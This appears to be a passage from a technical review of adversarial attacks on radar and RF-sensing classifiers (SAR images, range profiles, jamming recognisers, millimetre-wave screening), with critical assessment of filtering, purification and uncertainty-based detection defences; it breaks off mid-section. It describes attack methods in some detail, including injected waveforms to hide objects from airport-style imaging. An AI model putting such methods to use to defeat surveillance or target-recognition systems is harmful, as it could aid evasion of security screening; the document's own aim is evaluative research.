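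The network had to distinguish five scenes: a pedestrian, a cyclist and the three possible pairs. Its accuracy was 88.5% without the attack and, according to the paper's abstract, below 10% with it. Guessing would give 20%, so the network made systematic errors. The random version was more effective overall and prevented the network from recognising any lone pedestrian or cyclist. The whole test was simulated, including the people's movements and the Wi-Fi frames.

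The attack removes or displaces the information that any classifier would need, without using the classifier's gradient or outputs. Loupa and colleagues also propose it as a way to protect people from unauthorised monitoring. A receiver might be able to undo the attack, because all echoes in a frame carry the same false factor. A strong reflection from a wall should show no frequency shift, so the receiver could use it to find the factor and divide it out. Loupa and colleagues do not report testing such a receiver.

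### Range profiles

A high-resolution range profile shows echo strength by distance along the radar's line of sight. To compute it, the radar compares the received signal x with a copy of the transmitted pulse s at every possible delay n:

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] · s*[k − n].

The star means the phase is reversed. The sum is large when x contains an echo with a delay of n samples, because all the terms have the same phase. Engineers call this step matched filtering or pulse compression, and the magnitude |y[n]| is the profile. With a bandwidth of 300 MHz, each range cell is half a metre long, so a 24-metre aircraft seen from the front fills about 48 cells. A profile is available much sooner than a SAR image because the radar does not need to gather echoes along a flight path, as *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes.

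The review *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Journal of Radars*, 2023) divides attacks on range profiles into two groups. Attacks in one group treat the profile as a single-row image and change every cell. One such attack made a network label an An-26 transport aircraft as a Yak-42 airliner. *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition* proposed four methods, including one that computes a single fixed pattern for all profiles. According to the review, that paper's tests used profiles derived from MSTAR. Attacks of this kind need little computation, but Gao and colleagues consider them hard to turn into a signal.

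The other approach changes only certain cells on the target. A search by differential evolution finds the cells where an added pulse most affects the classifier's output, and a deception jammer (a device that transmits false echoes) would then supply the pulses. In the review's example, the network misclassifies an An-26 as a small Cessna. Gao and colleagues consider this approach easier to carry out, but note that it ignores the aircraft's attitude, to which range profiles are very sensitive. It also has the same phase problem as the scatterer attacks, because a false pulse can strengthen or weaken the true echo in its cell. Three of the four studies in the review's summary use the same three aircraft types, so their results may not carry over to a larger set of targets.

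In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no defence designed for range profiles. They suggested borrowing from speech recognition, where defenders disturb or compress a recording before classifying it. *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) describes a defence that combines adversarial training, a network that removes noise from the input, and an anomaly detector that runs after classification. On 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target, it reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%. Accuracy on unchanged profiles fell by 2.1 percentage points, and classification took less than 20% longer. The abstract lists PGD, its one-step predecessor and a transfer attack, but no attack designed to get past all three parts of the defence, so the 9.2% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who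 knows how it works.

### Jamming and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack delivered by a jammer can look like ordinary jamming. Noise jamming masks the echoes, and deceptive jamming sends back altered copies of the radar's pulse to create false targets or distort real ones. Both can work on a radar without a neural network, whereas an adversarial example depends on errors that a particular classifier, or a group of similar classifiers, has learned. Researchers can test for this dependence by replacing the calculated signal with a random one of equal power. If the classifier fails just as often, calculating the signal did not make the attack more effective.

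Ordinary jamming can also make a classifier fail. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) study jammers that record slices of the radar's pulse and send them back. The copies distort the range profile in a way that depends on the jammer's settings, and a mathematical description of this distortion is used in training the network. *JointHRRP-Net* addresses the overlap of echoes, jamming and noise after pulse compression, which makes the target's peaks hard to pick out. In both cases, the input has lost information about the target or the jamming has hidden it, so a fall in accuracy under interference does not by itself show that someone has exploited the classifier.

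By this standard, the Wi-Fi attack is closer to deceptive jamming than to an adversarial attack. The attack on selected range cells combines the two, because the jammer supplies the pulses and the network's errors determine where they go.

Researchers have also combined ordinary jamming with adversarial attacks by targeting the network that a radar uses to identify jamming. Some radars, often called cognitive radars, recognise the type of jamming they face in order to choose a countermeasure. In *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self-Adaption DeepFool Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Li and Zhang (2024) add the smallest adversarial change they can find to a jamming signal so that the radar mistakes its type. The main signal still jams the radar in the usual way.

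Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, developed a black-box version of this attack. The victims are nine networks that sort one-dimensional signals of 2,000 complex samples into ten jamming types. They don't identify targets. The attacker computes the change δ on a substitute network and searches for one that still works after distortion:

maximise E_T[L(F(T(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05.

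The signal is scaled to between −1 and 1, T is a random distortion and E_T is the average over many of them. For each T, the method cuts the signal into three pieces at random points, shifts each piece slightly in time, and then either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. Cutting the signal stops the change from depending too much on long patterns that only the substitute network has learned. In a test of the settings, the attack fooled other networks 67.5% of the time with three pieces and 47.3% with one.

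In the main test, the average success rate over all 72 pairs of different networks was 67.0%, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. The networks had recognised at least 98% of the unaltered signals. Attacks computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, 76.9% of the time, but Transformers only 52.7% of the time. Transformers were also harder to fool in the SAR attacks.

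Xing and colleagues tested their attack only in simulation. They report 100% success under every time shift and phase rotation they tested, but they started from 256 examples that had already fooled the network. They also passed one type of jamming through a matched filter and found that the false targets kept their full strength while the noise floor rose by 5.8 dB. They call this a minor rise that detectors would tolerate, but it is almost a fourfold increase in power, and CFAR detectors raise their threshold in proportion to the surrounding power. Whether the increase matters depends on how strong the radar's own noise is, and they report no trial with a detector. Computing each signal took 0.8 seconds, and they acknowledge that a jammer may have to react within microseconds.

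### Injected signals in millimetre-wave imaging

Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, attack the step that forms an image from the received signals. Near-field millimeter-wave imaging resembles SAR at very short range and is used, for example, to screen airport passengers. The paper covers attacks on ten image-reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five that use machine learning, none of which is a classifier.

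The radar sweeps its frequency steadily and mixes each echo with the outgoing signal. A longer delay gives a higher difference frequency, so a Fourier transform sorts the echoes by distance. An antenna repeats this at many positions across a plane. If α is the list of reflection strengths in the scene and H describes how a wave travels between each point and each antenna position, the measurements are

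y = Hα + a + v,

where a is the attacker's contribution and v is noise. The simplest classical algorithm, back-projection, multiplies y by the conjugate transpose of H, which undoes the expected phase shifts and adds the results. Because this operation is linear, the image is the true scene plus the image of a, and the attacker can hide an object by making the two cancel.

The attack sets one complex number per antenna position, which determines the strength and phase of the injected signal. These numbers form the list w, and the attacker chooses them to minimise

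‖(image under attack) − (desired image)‖² + λ‖w‖².

The second term keeps the power low. To hide an object, the desired image is blank, and to swap it, the desired image shows something else. For comparison, Dorje and colleagues also injected signals with random weights. The table gives the mean ratio of attack power to the power of the radar's sensing signal:

| Algorithms | Hide the object | Swap the object | Random weights |
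|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.23 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Learned | 4.6 | 1.5 | 10 |

The team chose the ratio of 10 for random weights in advance. At that power, the injected signal made the reconstructed images practically blank, much as ordinary jamming would. With back-projection, calculated weights hid an object at an average ratio of 0.06, less than a hundredth of that. This comparison suggests a large gain from optimisation but doesn't measure it exactly, because the team gives no results for random weights at lower power.

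Dorje and colleagues also capped the ratio at 0.1 and measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. With back-projection, the attacked image had a mean similarity of 0.97 to the blank image and 0.08 to the true one, so the object had disappeared. The range migration algorithm, which is also classical, produced images with a similarity of 0.40 to both. The paper's description of the classical algorithms as highly vulnerable under this cap is therefore too broad for attacks that hide objects. With the learned algorithms, the attacked images had a similarity of at most 0.33 to the blank image and stayed closer to the true ones.

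The team concludes that learned algorithms are more robust than classical ones, but the comparison has several weaknesses. One of the five learned algorithms needed a ratio of 12.5 to hide an object, which raised their mean from 2.6 to 4.6. Three of the five could process only simulated data, while the classical algorithms could use measured signals. A gradient search may also work less well on a deep network than on a linear formula. If so, a better search would need less power to hide an object from the learned algorithms.

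The measurements came from two small radars operating at 76 to 81 GHz. One scanned more than ten objects from 23 centimetres away, and the other transmitted the attack signal. In a measured example, the injected signal added a separate peak to the spectrum, equivalent to a false object at another distance. The team simulated the complete attacks by using the recorded signals to calculate what the radar would have reconstructed if someone had injected the chosen weights at every position.

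Such an attack would require a transmitter that matches the radar's timing and frequency at each of 31,250 antenna positions. Dorje and colleagues say today's low-cost hardware does not support this. The attacker must also know the scan pattern, the transmitted signal and, for the strongest version of the attack, the signal the radar receives. The team proposes two defences but has not tested them. Radars could vary their waveform unpredictably, so that an attacker cannot synchronise with it, and could check whether echoes from different antenna positions are consistent.

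## Filtering the image before classification

An operator who can't keep false echoes out of the radar can still filter the image before the network classifies it. Filters are among the easiest defences to try, because they need no knowledge of the attack and often no retraining of the classifier. A filter can help only if the attacker's changes differ from the vehicle's own echoes in a way it can use. PGD's faint, fine-grained pattern does differ, but an added scatterer looks much like any other scatterer because the same imaging process shapes both.

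### How simple filters act on a change

Peng and colleagues tried four simple treatments on attacked images: adding random noise, Gaussian filtering, median filtering, and shrinking the image then enlarging it.

Adding random noise to an attacked image doesn't remove the adversarial change, and it seldom disturbs the change enough to restore the right label. A rough calculation shows why, assuming that all 7,744 pixels of an 88 by 88 image matter equally to the network. PGD with a limit of 1.4/255, about 0.0055, moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up to 7,744 × 0.0055, or about 43 units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is nearly twice as strong at each pixel, but it helps about as often as it harms, so its effects mostly cancel. Their typical sum is √7,744 × 0.01, or 0.88 units, about a fiftieth of PGD's effect.

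A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With a standard deviation of one pixel and a 3 by 3 window, the pixel itself has a weight of 0.20, each of its four direct neighbours 0.12 and each diagonal neighbour 0.08. If PGD raises some pixels and lowers others without a regular pattern, each pixel keeps a fifth of its own change, and the neighbours' contributions largely cancel.

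A median filter sorts the values in the window and keeps the middle one. Take a single bright pixel of 0.80 on ground of 0.02. The window around it contains eight values of 0.02 and one of 0.80, so the fifth of the nine sorted values is 0.02 and the bright pixel vanishes. Now take a broader response with 0.80 at its centre, 0.50 at the four direct neighbours and 0.30 at the four diagonal ones. The sorted values are four of 0.30, four of 0.50 and one of 0.80, and the fifth is 0.50. The peak is lower, but it is still far above the ground. The table gives the results of both filters:

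| Pixel | Before | Gaussian | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bright pixel | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Ground directly beside it | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Broad response, centre | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Broad response, direct neighbours | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Broad response, diagonal neighbours | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A Gaussian filter spreads an isolated pixel over its neighbours, while a median filter removes it. A bright patch survives a 3 by 3 median filter only if it fills at least five of the nine pixels in some window. An adversarial scatterer easily meets this condition because 99% of its energy is spread over about 50 pixels on average.

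The median filter affects PGD's pattern in another way, by moving its changes to different pixels. On speckled ground, the middle value usually comes from a neighbouring pixel and includes the change the attack made there. That change may be as large as before, but the attack calculated it for a different place, so it no longer reliably pushes the network towards a wrong classification.

Resizing can remove part of an attack because most of the networks take enlarged images. AConvNet takes images of 88 by 88 pixels, but the other seven networks take 224 by 224, so software enlarges the same image for them. A pixel attack on the enlarged image can alter 50,176 values separately. Shrinking the image to 88 by 88 and enlarging it again discards much of the detail this attack adds. An attack on the original 88 by 88 image does not add this extra detail.

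### The comparison on eight networks

Peng and colleagues applied the four treatments to images from their earlier tests, which all eight networks had classified correctly before the attacks. The filter window was 3 by 3 pixels for AConvNet and 7 by 7 for the others; the two sizes cover nearly the same area of the scene. The table gives mean fooling rates in per cent, with the pixel attacks under the limits that match three scatterers. "PGD, few pixels" is a variant that can change only about as many pixels as three scatterers cover, but by much larger amounts.

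| Treatment | PGD | PGD, few pixels | Three scatterers | Speckle-variant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 80.4 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Noise | 49.4 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| Gaussian filter | 12.1 | 39.8 | 70.4 | 83.4 |
| Median filter | 7.6 | 0.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Resizing | 8.5 | 41.3 | not tested | 83.1 |

The paper lists 87.2% for three scatterers after resizing, but this figure doesn't test resizing, because SMGAA creates its images at 88 by 88 and the team therefore didn't resize them. The other resizing results show mainly that attacks computed on an enlarged image depend on detail that the original image can't hold. An attacker who changes the image before the software enlarges it would avoid this problem.

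The median filter removed 86% of PGD's successes, 28% of the three-scatterer attack's and 10% of the speckle-variant attack's. Results were similar with fewer scatterers. The fooling rate fell from 53.7% to 40.1% with one scatterer and from 77.1% to 56.5% with two. Three scatterers would still fool the filtered networks on most images, so testing the filter only against PGD would make it seem more effective than it is.

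Even for PGD, the low rates in the table don't show that a filter would stop the attack at its usual strength. The attack in this test was limited to about 1.4/255, less than a tenth of the usual 16/255. If the Gaussian filter leaves each pixel between 16% and 20% of its own change, depending on the window, PGD at the usual limit would still have an effect equivalent to about 3/255 after filtering, twice as strong as the unfiltered attack in this test.

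Attacks that search for the smallest possible change were the easiest to disrupt. One of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, fooled the networks on 99.8% of untreated images, but on only 19.3% after added noise and 0.2% after Gaussian filtering. It stops almost as soon as the label changes, so a small disturbance can restore the correct label. SMGAA also stops early, which may explain some of its drop in success. A longer search might produce scatterers that survive filtering more often.

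None of the attacks took the filters into account. The scatterers survive filtering because the radar's resolution makes them several pixels wide, and the speckle-variant attack was designed to transfer between networks. The attack success rates after filtering are therefore closer to a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve than to an estimate of it. Estimating that requires a separate test, with the attack computed through the filter.

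Peng and colleagues don't report how accurately the networks classify clean images after filtering, but their results for other attacks provide indirect evidence. After median filtering, the few-pixel version of PGD fooled the networks on only 0.2% of images. The filter deletes nearly all of that attack's isolated pixels, so what remains is close to a filtered clean image. Median filtering therefore probably does little damage to these images, and the Carlini–Wagner result suggests the same for the Gaussian filter. But these images were easy for all eight networks to classify before filtering. Filtering could do more damage to images near the boundary between two classes.

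A stronger filter would remove more of each scatterer. A 9 by 9 median window deletes any bright patch that never fills at least 41 of its 81 pixels, which includes most compact peaks. But the vehicle's corners and edges produce peaks of the same width, and the classifier relies on them. A filter that works only by size and smoothness can't separate the vehicle's peaks from similar ones.

### Why the speckle-variant attack survives

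The speckle-variant attack changes pixel values directly, like PGD, but smooths the gradient before each step. Peng and colleagues describe it as manipulating the speckle pattern so that the attack works better on unknown networks. In the version they used for this comparison, each step is

δ ← δ + α · G/‖G‖₂, with G = m ⊙ (W ∗ ∇ₓL).

W is a Gaussian window of 15 by 15 pixels, the star means smoothing with that window, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask m presumably keeps the change near the target. The step size α is a tenth of the total limit. Smoothing the gradient makes neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts in the same direction, and a small filter has little effect on such a change. For example, a smooth bump with a standard deviation of 3 pixels keeps 90% of its height after a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

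The attack was also much stronger than PGD. Under the limit that matches three scatterers, the square root of the summed squared changes could reach 3.58 in an 88 by 88 image, compared with only 0.48 for PGD at its limit of 1.4/255 per pixel. The gap between 77.0% and 7.6% after median filtering therefore reflects both smoothness and strength. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but running PGD with the larger limit and no smoothing would.

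Filtering can still stop some strong attacks, though. The team also tested LaVAN, an attack from photograph research that places a compact patch of visible noise in the image, with no limit on its strength. It fooled the networks on 38.9% of images before filtering, 2.7% after Gaussian filtering and 2.2% after median filtering. The patch is far wider than the filter window, so the filter can't delete it as it deletes an isolated pixel, but it does destroy the pixel-to-pixel pattern inside the patch.

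So smoothness strongly affects whether an attack survives filtering, and an attacker can achieve it without adding reflectors. The speckle-variant attack had a higher fooling rate than the scatterers after every filter, but it still needs access to the stored image.

### Learned filters

A fixed filter treats every image the same way, whereas a learned filter is a neural network trained on clean images to restore what such an image normally contains. Researchers call this learned approach purification. *Fragile by Design* (2025), which concerns image generators, describes it as moving an input back towards the set of clean images, usually by removing noise or reconstructing the image. The paper adds that purification, unlike adversarial training, can protect a classifier without retraining it.

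One way to build a learned filter is the variational autoencoder. An encoder converts the image x into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. Training minimises

(the average of ‖x − D(z)‖²) + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where D is the decoder, q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed reference distribution. The second term, a measure of how far q is from p, penalises the encoder for storing too much detail. Since z is short, the encoder has to drop whatever contributes least to rebuilding the training images. A faint pattern that never occurs in those images should be among the first things lost.

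*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) adapts this idea to radar with a network called SGCIF-VAE. The network locates the target's strong scattering points and extracts topological features from them, which describe how the points relate to one another. The paper argues that attacks disturb these features less than they disturb the image's appearance. A weighting step then adds information about spatial structure to the reconstructed image.

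During training, one part of the loss separates information that helps identify the class from information that doesn't. Another part, an information bottleneck, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It widens the gap between the mutual information of the latent numbers z with the input and that of z with the reconstruction. This is meant to produce an image that keeps the vehicle's identity and loses the attacker's additions.

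The abstract reports accuracy on MSTAR of over 90% under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones, but doesn't name the attacks or give their limits. Accuracy depends heavily on these limits. In Peng and colleagues' tests, an AConvNet without any defence classified 94.7% of the images correctly under PGD with a limit of 1.4/255, but only 41.9% with a limit of 4/255. A figure of over 90% may therefore be little evidence that the filter works if "weak" means about 1/255, but would be a considerable achievement if it means 8/255. Testing the same network without the filter, under the same attack, would show how much the filter helps.

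Treating strong scattering points as the stable part of the image makes sense against PGD, which barely moves them, but it may be a weakness against SMGAA, which adds such points. A false peak on the vehicle would enter the topological features along with the real ones, and the filter might then restore it as if it were real. The abstract mentions no test with added scatterers.

The split between relevant and irrelevant content also depends on the training data. The ground in MSTAR images helps to identify the vehicle, so a filter trained on those labels may learn to preserve it. The paper reports good results across various operating conditions, but these test whether the filter depends on the ground only if the conditions include changes of scene, not just changes in viewing angle or vehicle version.

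Shen and colleagues' defence for range profiles also includes a learned denoiser, but their result for the full combination does not isolate the denoiser's effect.

### Diffusion models and diffusion equations

Much recent work on purification uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. The defender first adds noise to the suspect image x,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

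where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller a means more noise. The model then removes the noise in small steps. Unlike the added noise in the 2022 comparison, this treatment ends with a reconstruction. The model has learned what clean images look like, so it has no particular reason to rebuild an attacker's pattern once noise has buried it.

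With a = 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A PGD change of 16/255 shrinks to 0.06, a fifth of the noise. A scatterer of 0.80 shrinks to 0.76, more than twice the noise, and it changes several pixels in the same direction, so the model would probably treat it as part of the scene. With a = 0.2, the scatterer falls to 0.36 and the noise rises to 0.89, which might hide the scatterer. But the vehicle's own peaks would be just as hard to recover, and the model might reconstruct a convincing image of the wrong vehicle.

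A similar trade-off appears in research on photographs. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that earlier methods damage too much of an image's content. *NADD* (2026) uses far more noise than usual to resist white-box attacks, and adds a correction during reconstruction to recover image quality. It reports 44.23% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and describes this as a record for both diffusion purification and adversarial training. Even so, more than half of the attacked images were misclassified. ImageNet is a much harder task than MSTAR, so the figure doesn't predict how well the method would work on MSTAR's ten vehicle types.

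Another problem is that the MSTAR training set is small and varies little. A diffusion model that learned these images closely might remove anything unfamiliar, including a real vehicle's unusual equipment. Its results on the MSTAR test images would still look excellent, because those images are so similar to the training set.

A diffusion equation, which is different from a diffusion model, lets brightness spread between neighbouring pixels, much as heat spreads through metal, and can slow the spread near edges to keep them sharp. *Adversarial attack priors based nondivergence diffusion equation* (2026) uses one to remove noise from SAR images. The paper proves that the equation has exactly one solution and reports strong robustness to adversarial attacks, with better noise suppression and structure preservation than competing methods. Noise suppression and structure preservation are measures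 of image quality, and a filter that scores well on both could still leave a sharp false peak in place because it is designed to preserve structure. Testing its effect on classification would require running a classifier on the filtered images.

### An attack that bends the image

Every filter described so far targets something the attacker has added. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that instead moves the existing content, slightly stretching and squeezing the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet.

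The attack divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and places a control point at the centre of each cell. Moving these nine points determines the whole deformation through a thin-plate spline, a formula for a smoothly bending surface. The new horizontal coordinate of a pixel at (u, v) is

g(u, v) = a₁ + a₂u + a₃v + Σᵢ wᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² ln r,

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th control point. The attack solves for the coefficients a and w from the positions of the nine points, and a second formula of the same kind gives the vertical coordinate. The attacker therefore has only 18 numbers to adjust, three fewer than SMGAA with three scatterers.

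Because the deformation is differentiable, the search can follow the gradient as PGD does. It averages the gradient over several warped copies to reduce errors and carries some of each step into the next. The middle control point lies on the vehicle and can move only a little, while the eight others lie on the ground and can move further. Zhang and colleagues set these limits because classifiers rely heavily on the background and people are less likely to notice changes there.

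A small filter can't reverse an attack that warps the image. If the attack shifts part of the image one pixel to the left, the output of a median or Gaussian filter for that part also shifts one pixel to the left. This holds approximately for a smooth warp, since each small area moves almost as a unit. The warp adds no noise or isolated bright pixels for the filter to remove. A learned filter might do better if it could predict what the undistorted scene should look like, but the speckle on a patch of grass has no correct arrangement to restore.

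On eight networks, SRAW had an average success rate of 78.62%, compared with 72.95% for PGD and 74.11% for the best competitor. Zhang and colleagues then tested three defences on one of the networks, a ResNet. JPEG compression acts as a filter: it divides the image into small blocks, expresses each as a sum of coarse and fine ripples, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. The third defence was adversarial training with PGD. The table gives success rates in per cent:

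| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.13 | 46.24 | 77.04 | 48.33 |
| DeCoWa | 76.51 | 73.91 | 77.04 | 43.64 |
| BSR | 73.11 | 69.20 | 75.99 | 48.85 |
| SRAW | 81.73 | 78.60 | 79.65 | 62.95 |

JPEG compression reduced SRAW's success by only 3 points, as expected of an attack that adds no fine pattern. DeCoWa also lost only 3 points, although it does add a pattern to the pixels. It warps the image during its search so that the pattern keeps working on distorted copies. BSR also transforms the image during its search, and it lost 4 points. Plain PGD is more fragile and lost 33 points. An additive attack can therefore survive compression if its search varies the image enough, even if it wasn't designed to withstand JPEG.

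Randomised smoothing had almost no effect, which agrees with the small effect of noise in Peng and colleagues' test. Three of the attacks compared, including DeCoWa and BSR, succeeded slightly more often under smoothing, although Zhang and colleagues say that all three defences weakened every attack. They don't give the noise strength, the compression quality or the defended network's accuracy on clean images, so stronger settings might have worked better, with some loss of accuracy.

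SRAW's lead over the other attacks is also less certain than its resistance to compression. The one-step predecessor of PGD beat PGD on three of the eight networks. A well-tuned attack with many steps should rarely lose to a one-step attack under the same limit, so PGD may not have been run at full strength. SRAW also changes the pixels more than PGD does, typically by about 8/255 per pixel (an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30.09 dB) against 6.8/255 (31.48 dB), though it does better on two measures that compare structure and appearance.

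The clean accuracy of 96% to 99.7% should also be treated with caution, because the team split MSTAR at random, with three training images for every test image. A test image will therefore often closely resemble a training image taken from an angle one degree away.

A more promising countermeasure would be to blank out the ground before classification. Most of the movement the attack is permitted is in the ground, so the attacker would have to rely on the small movement allowed on the vehicle. The defence might reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly, since hiding the ground barely reduced accuracy on MSTAR in Shaya's masking experiment. However, the software would need to find the vehicle's outline correctly in the warped image, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this defence.

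For now, SRAW is an attack on stored images. Placing a few reflectors in a field would not shift the speckle across all of it. The SRAW paper calls a physical version challenging and suggests that deceptive jamming might be a way to achieve it.

### The method said to survive six defences

In *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (*Journal of Radars*), Su, Quan and colleagues (2025) report an attack that stays effective "under six different defense strategies". If the six included filters, this result would be important evidence for this comparison.

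The method tries to lower the classifier's accuracy while keeping the image similar to the original. It computes a pixel change on several substitute networks at once, using transformed copies of the image to help the change work on other networks too. The team gave half of the MSTAR images to the attacker and the other half to the networks under attack. An optimiser then produces a range of changes, from faint ones that cause few errors to strong ones that cause many. Finally, the team runs the YOLOv10 object detector on the attacked images to find the point at which it begins to detect the change.

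At that point, the perturbation factor is 0.031 (about 8/255) and the classifier's accuracy is 28.81%. The LPIPS distance from the original image is 0.407, where 0 means that a neural network responds to both images identically.

The table of defence strategies lists the names of six attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PGD and VT. FGSM is the one-step predecessor of PGD, the next three are versions of FGSM with repeated steps, and VT, or variance tuning, is a technique for making attacks transfer better. The table includes no explanation of how they served as defences. The team may have trained either the classifier or the detector on examples from each attack.

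The numbers favour the detector. The paper gives the same measurements for three different detection networks, and the two sets fit together closely:

| Listed as | Name | Perturbation factor | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Faster R-CNN | 0.0452 | 12.37 |
| Defence | FGSM | 0.0369 | 19.90 |
| Defence | I-FGSM | 0.0342 | 23.25 |
| Defence | MI-FGSM | 0.0338 | 24.05 |
| Defence | NI-FGSM | 0.0330 | 25.19 |
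| Detector | DETR | 0.0330 | 25.19 |
| Defence | PGD | 0.0315 | 27.41 |
| Defence | VT | 0.0310 | 28.81 |
| Detector | YOLOv10 | 0.0310 | 28.81 |

Accuracy rises steadily as the perturbation gets weaker, regardless of the row's label. Two of the defences have exactly the same values as two of the detectors, including the LPIPS distance. If each defence had altered the classifier or filtered its input, the accuracies would probably not fall on a single curve. Most likely, the classifier stayed the same throughout, and each defence only changed how strong the perturbation could be before a detector flagged it.

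On this reading, Su and colleagues measured how well the attack evades detectors trained in different ways, which is reasonable but isn't what the phrase "defense strategies" suggests. The abstract says that one parameter setting remains effective under all six, but the setting in the table ranges from 0.0310 to 0.0369. The results don't show how well the attack would work against a median filter, JPEG compression or a learned filter. Testing that would mean fixing the perturbation factor at 0.031, filtering the attacked images and recording the same classifier's accuracy before and after filtering.

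## Detecting attacked images by the classifier's uncertainty

A detector only has to mark an image as suspect so that an analyst can check it, whereas a filter has to restore the right label, which is hard when an added scatterer looks like part of the vehicle. In 2024 Ye and colleagues built a detector for images attacked with OTSA, their scatterer attack, which keeps the added scatterers on the vehicle. Their classifier gives a measure of its uncertainty with every label, and the detector flags any image whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

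### One network, many predictions

In a Bayesian network, each weight (a number that training adjusts) has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Before training, a prior distribution P(w) describes which weights w are plausible. The training data D turn it into a posterior distribution P(w|D), which favours weights that fit the data. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a useful network, so Ye and colleagues used variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In a common version, each weight's distribution is a bell curve, and training sets its centre and width.

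To classify an image x, the software draws a set of weights at random, runs the network with them and repeats this T times. The final prediction is the average of the T results:

P(y|x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σᵢ P(y|x, wᵢ).

If the training data settle what x is, nearly every draw gives the same answer. If they don't, weights that fit the training data equally well can give different answers for x. Mutual information measures this disagreement:

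I ≈ H((1/T) Σᵢ P(y|x, wᵢ)) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(P(y|x, wᵢ)).

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose a network has to choose between a tank and a truck, and the software runs it twice:

| Probability of "tank" in the two runs | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Mutual information |
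|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

When two runs give confident but opposite predictions that average to 50%, their mutual information is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1. For an ambiguous image on which both runs predict 50%, the average is the same, but the mutual information is zero because the predictions don't differ.

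Ye and colleagues took this measure from Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), which used photographs and handwritten digits. A detector shouldn't flag an image as an attack just because it is ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Smith and Gal therefore distinguish uncertainty that comes from the image itself from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. They hypothesize that attacked images lie away from natural ones, in regions where the training data doesn't constrain the network's output. If so, attacked images should have high mutual information.

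### The test on MSTAR

Ye and colleagues tested Bayesian versions of AConvNet, AlexNet and LConvNet against OTSA with one, two and three scatterers, in nine experiments. Each experiment used 500 clean and 500 attacked images from the MSTAR test set. The area under the ROC curve was near 0.9 every time. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the detector was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the clean images, it caught 66% to 86% of the attacked ones. At 20%, it caught 81% to 92%.

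To set the threshold, the team took 50 clean and 50 attacked images from each group of 1,000. An algorithm tried each image's uncertainty as the threshold and kept the value that caught the most attacks without exceeding the permitted share of false alarms. The 50 attacked images came from the same attack as the test images, but this probably gave little unfair advantage. Lowering the threshold never catches fewer attacks, so the algorithm lowers it as far as the false-alarm limit allows, and that depends almost entirely on the clean images.

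The small number of clean images is a bigger problem. A false-alarm rate of 10% estimated from 50 images has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a threshold meant to give 10% could easily give 6% or 14%. The detection rates also cover only one kind of attack, so they don't show how the detector would respond to PGD, to a warped image or to scatterers in the vehicle's shadow.

It is also unclear how many of the attacked images had fooled the classifier. With one scatterer, each network still classified more than a third of images correctly, and the paper doesn't mention removing failed attacks before measuring detection. An operator mainly needs to know how often the detector flags images the classifier has mislabelled, and that rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

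### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the images in the test were attacked, which would be very unusual in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are attacked and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The detector flags 99 of the 990 clean images and about 7 to 9 of the attacked ones. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacked images, using the same detection rates of 66% to 86%:

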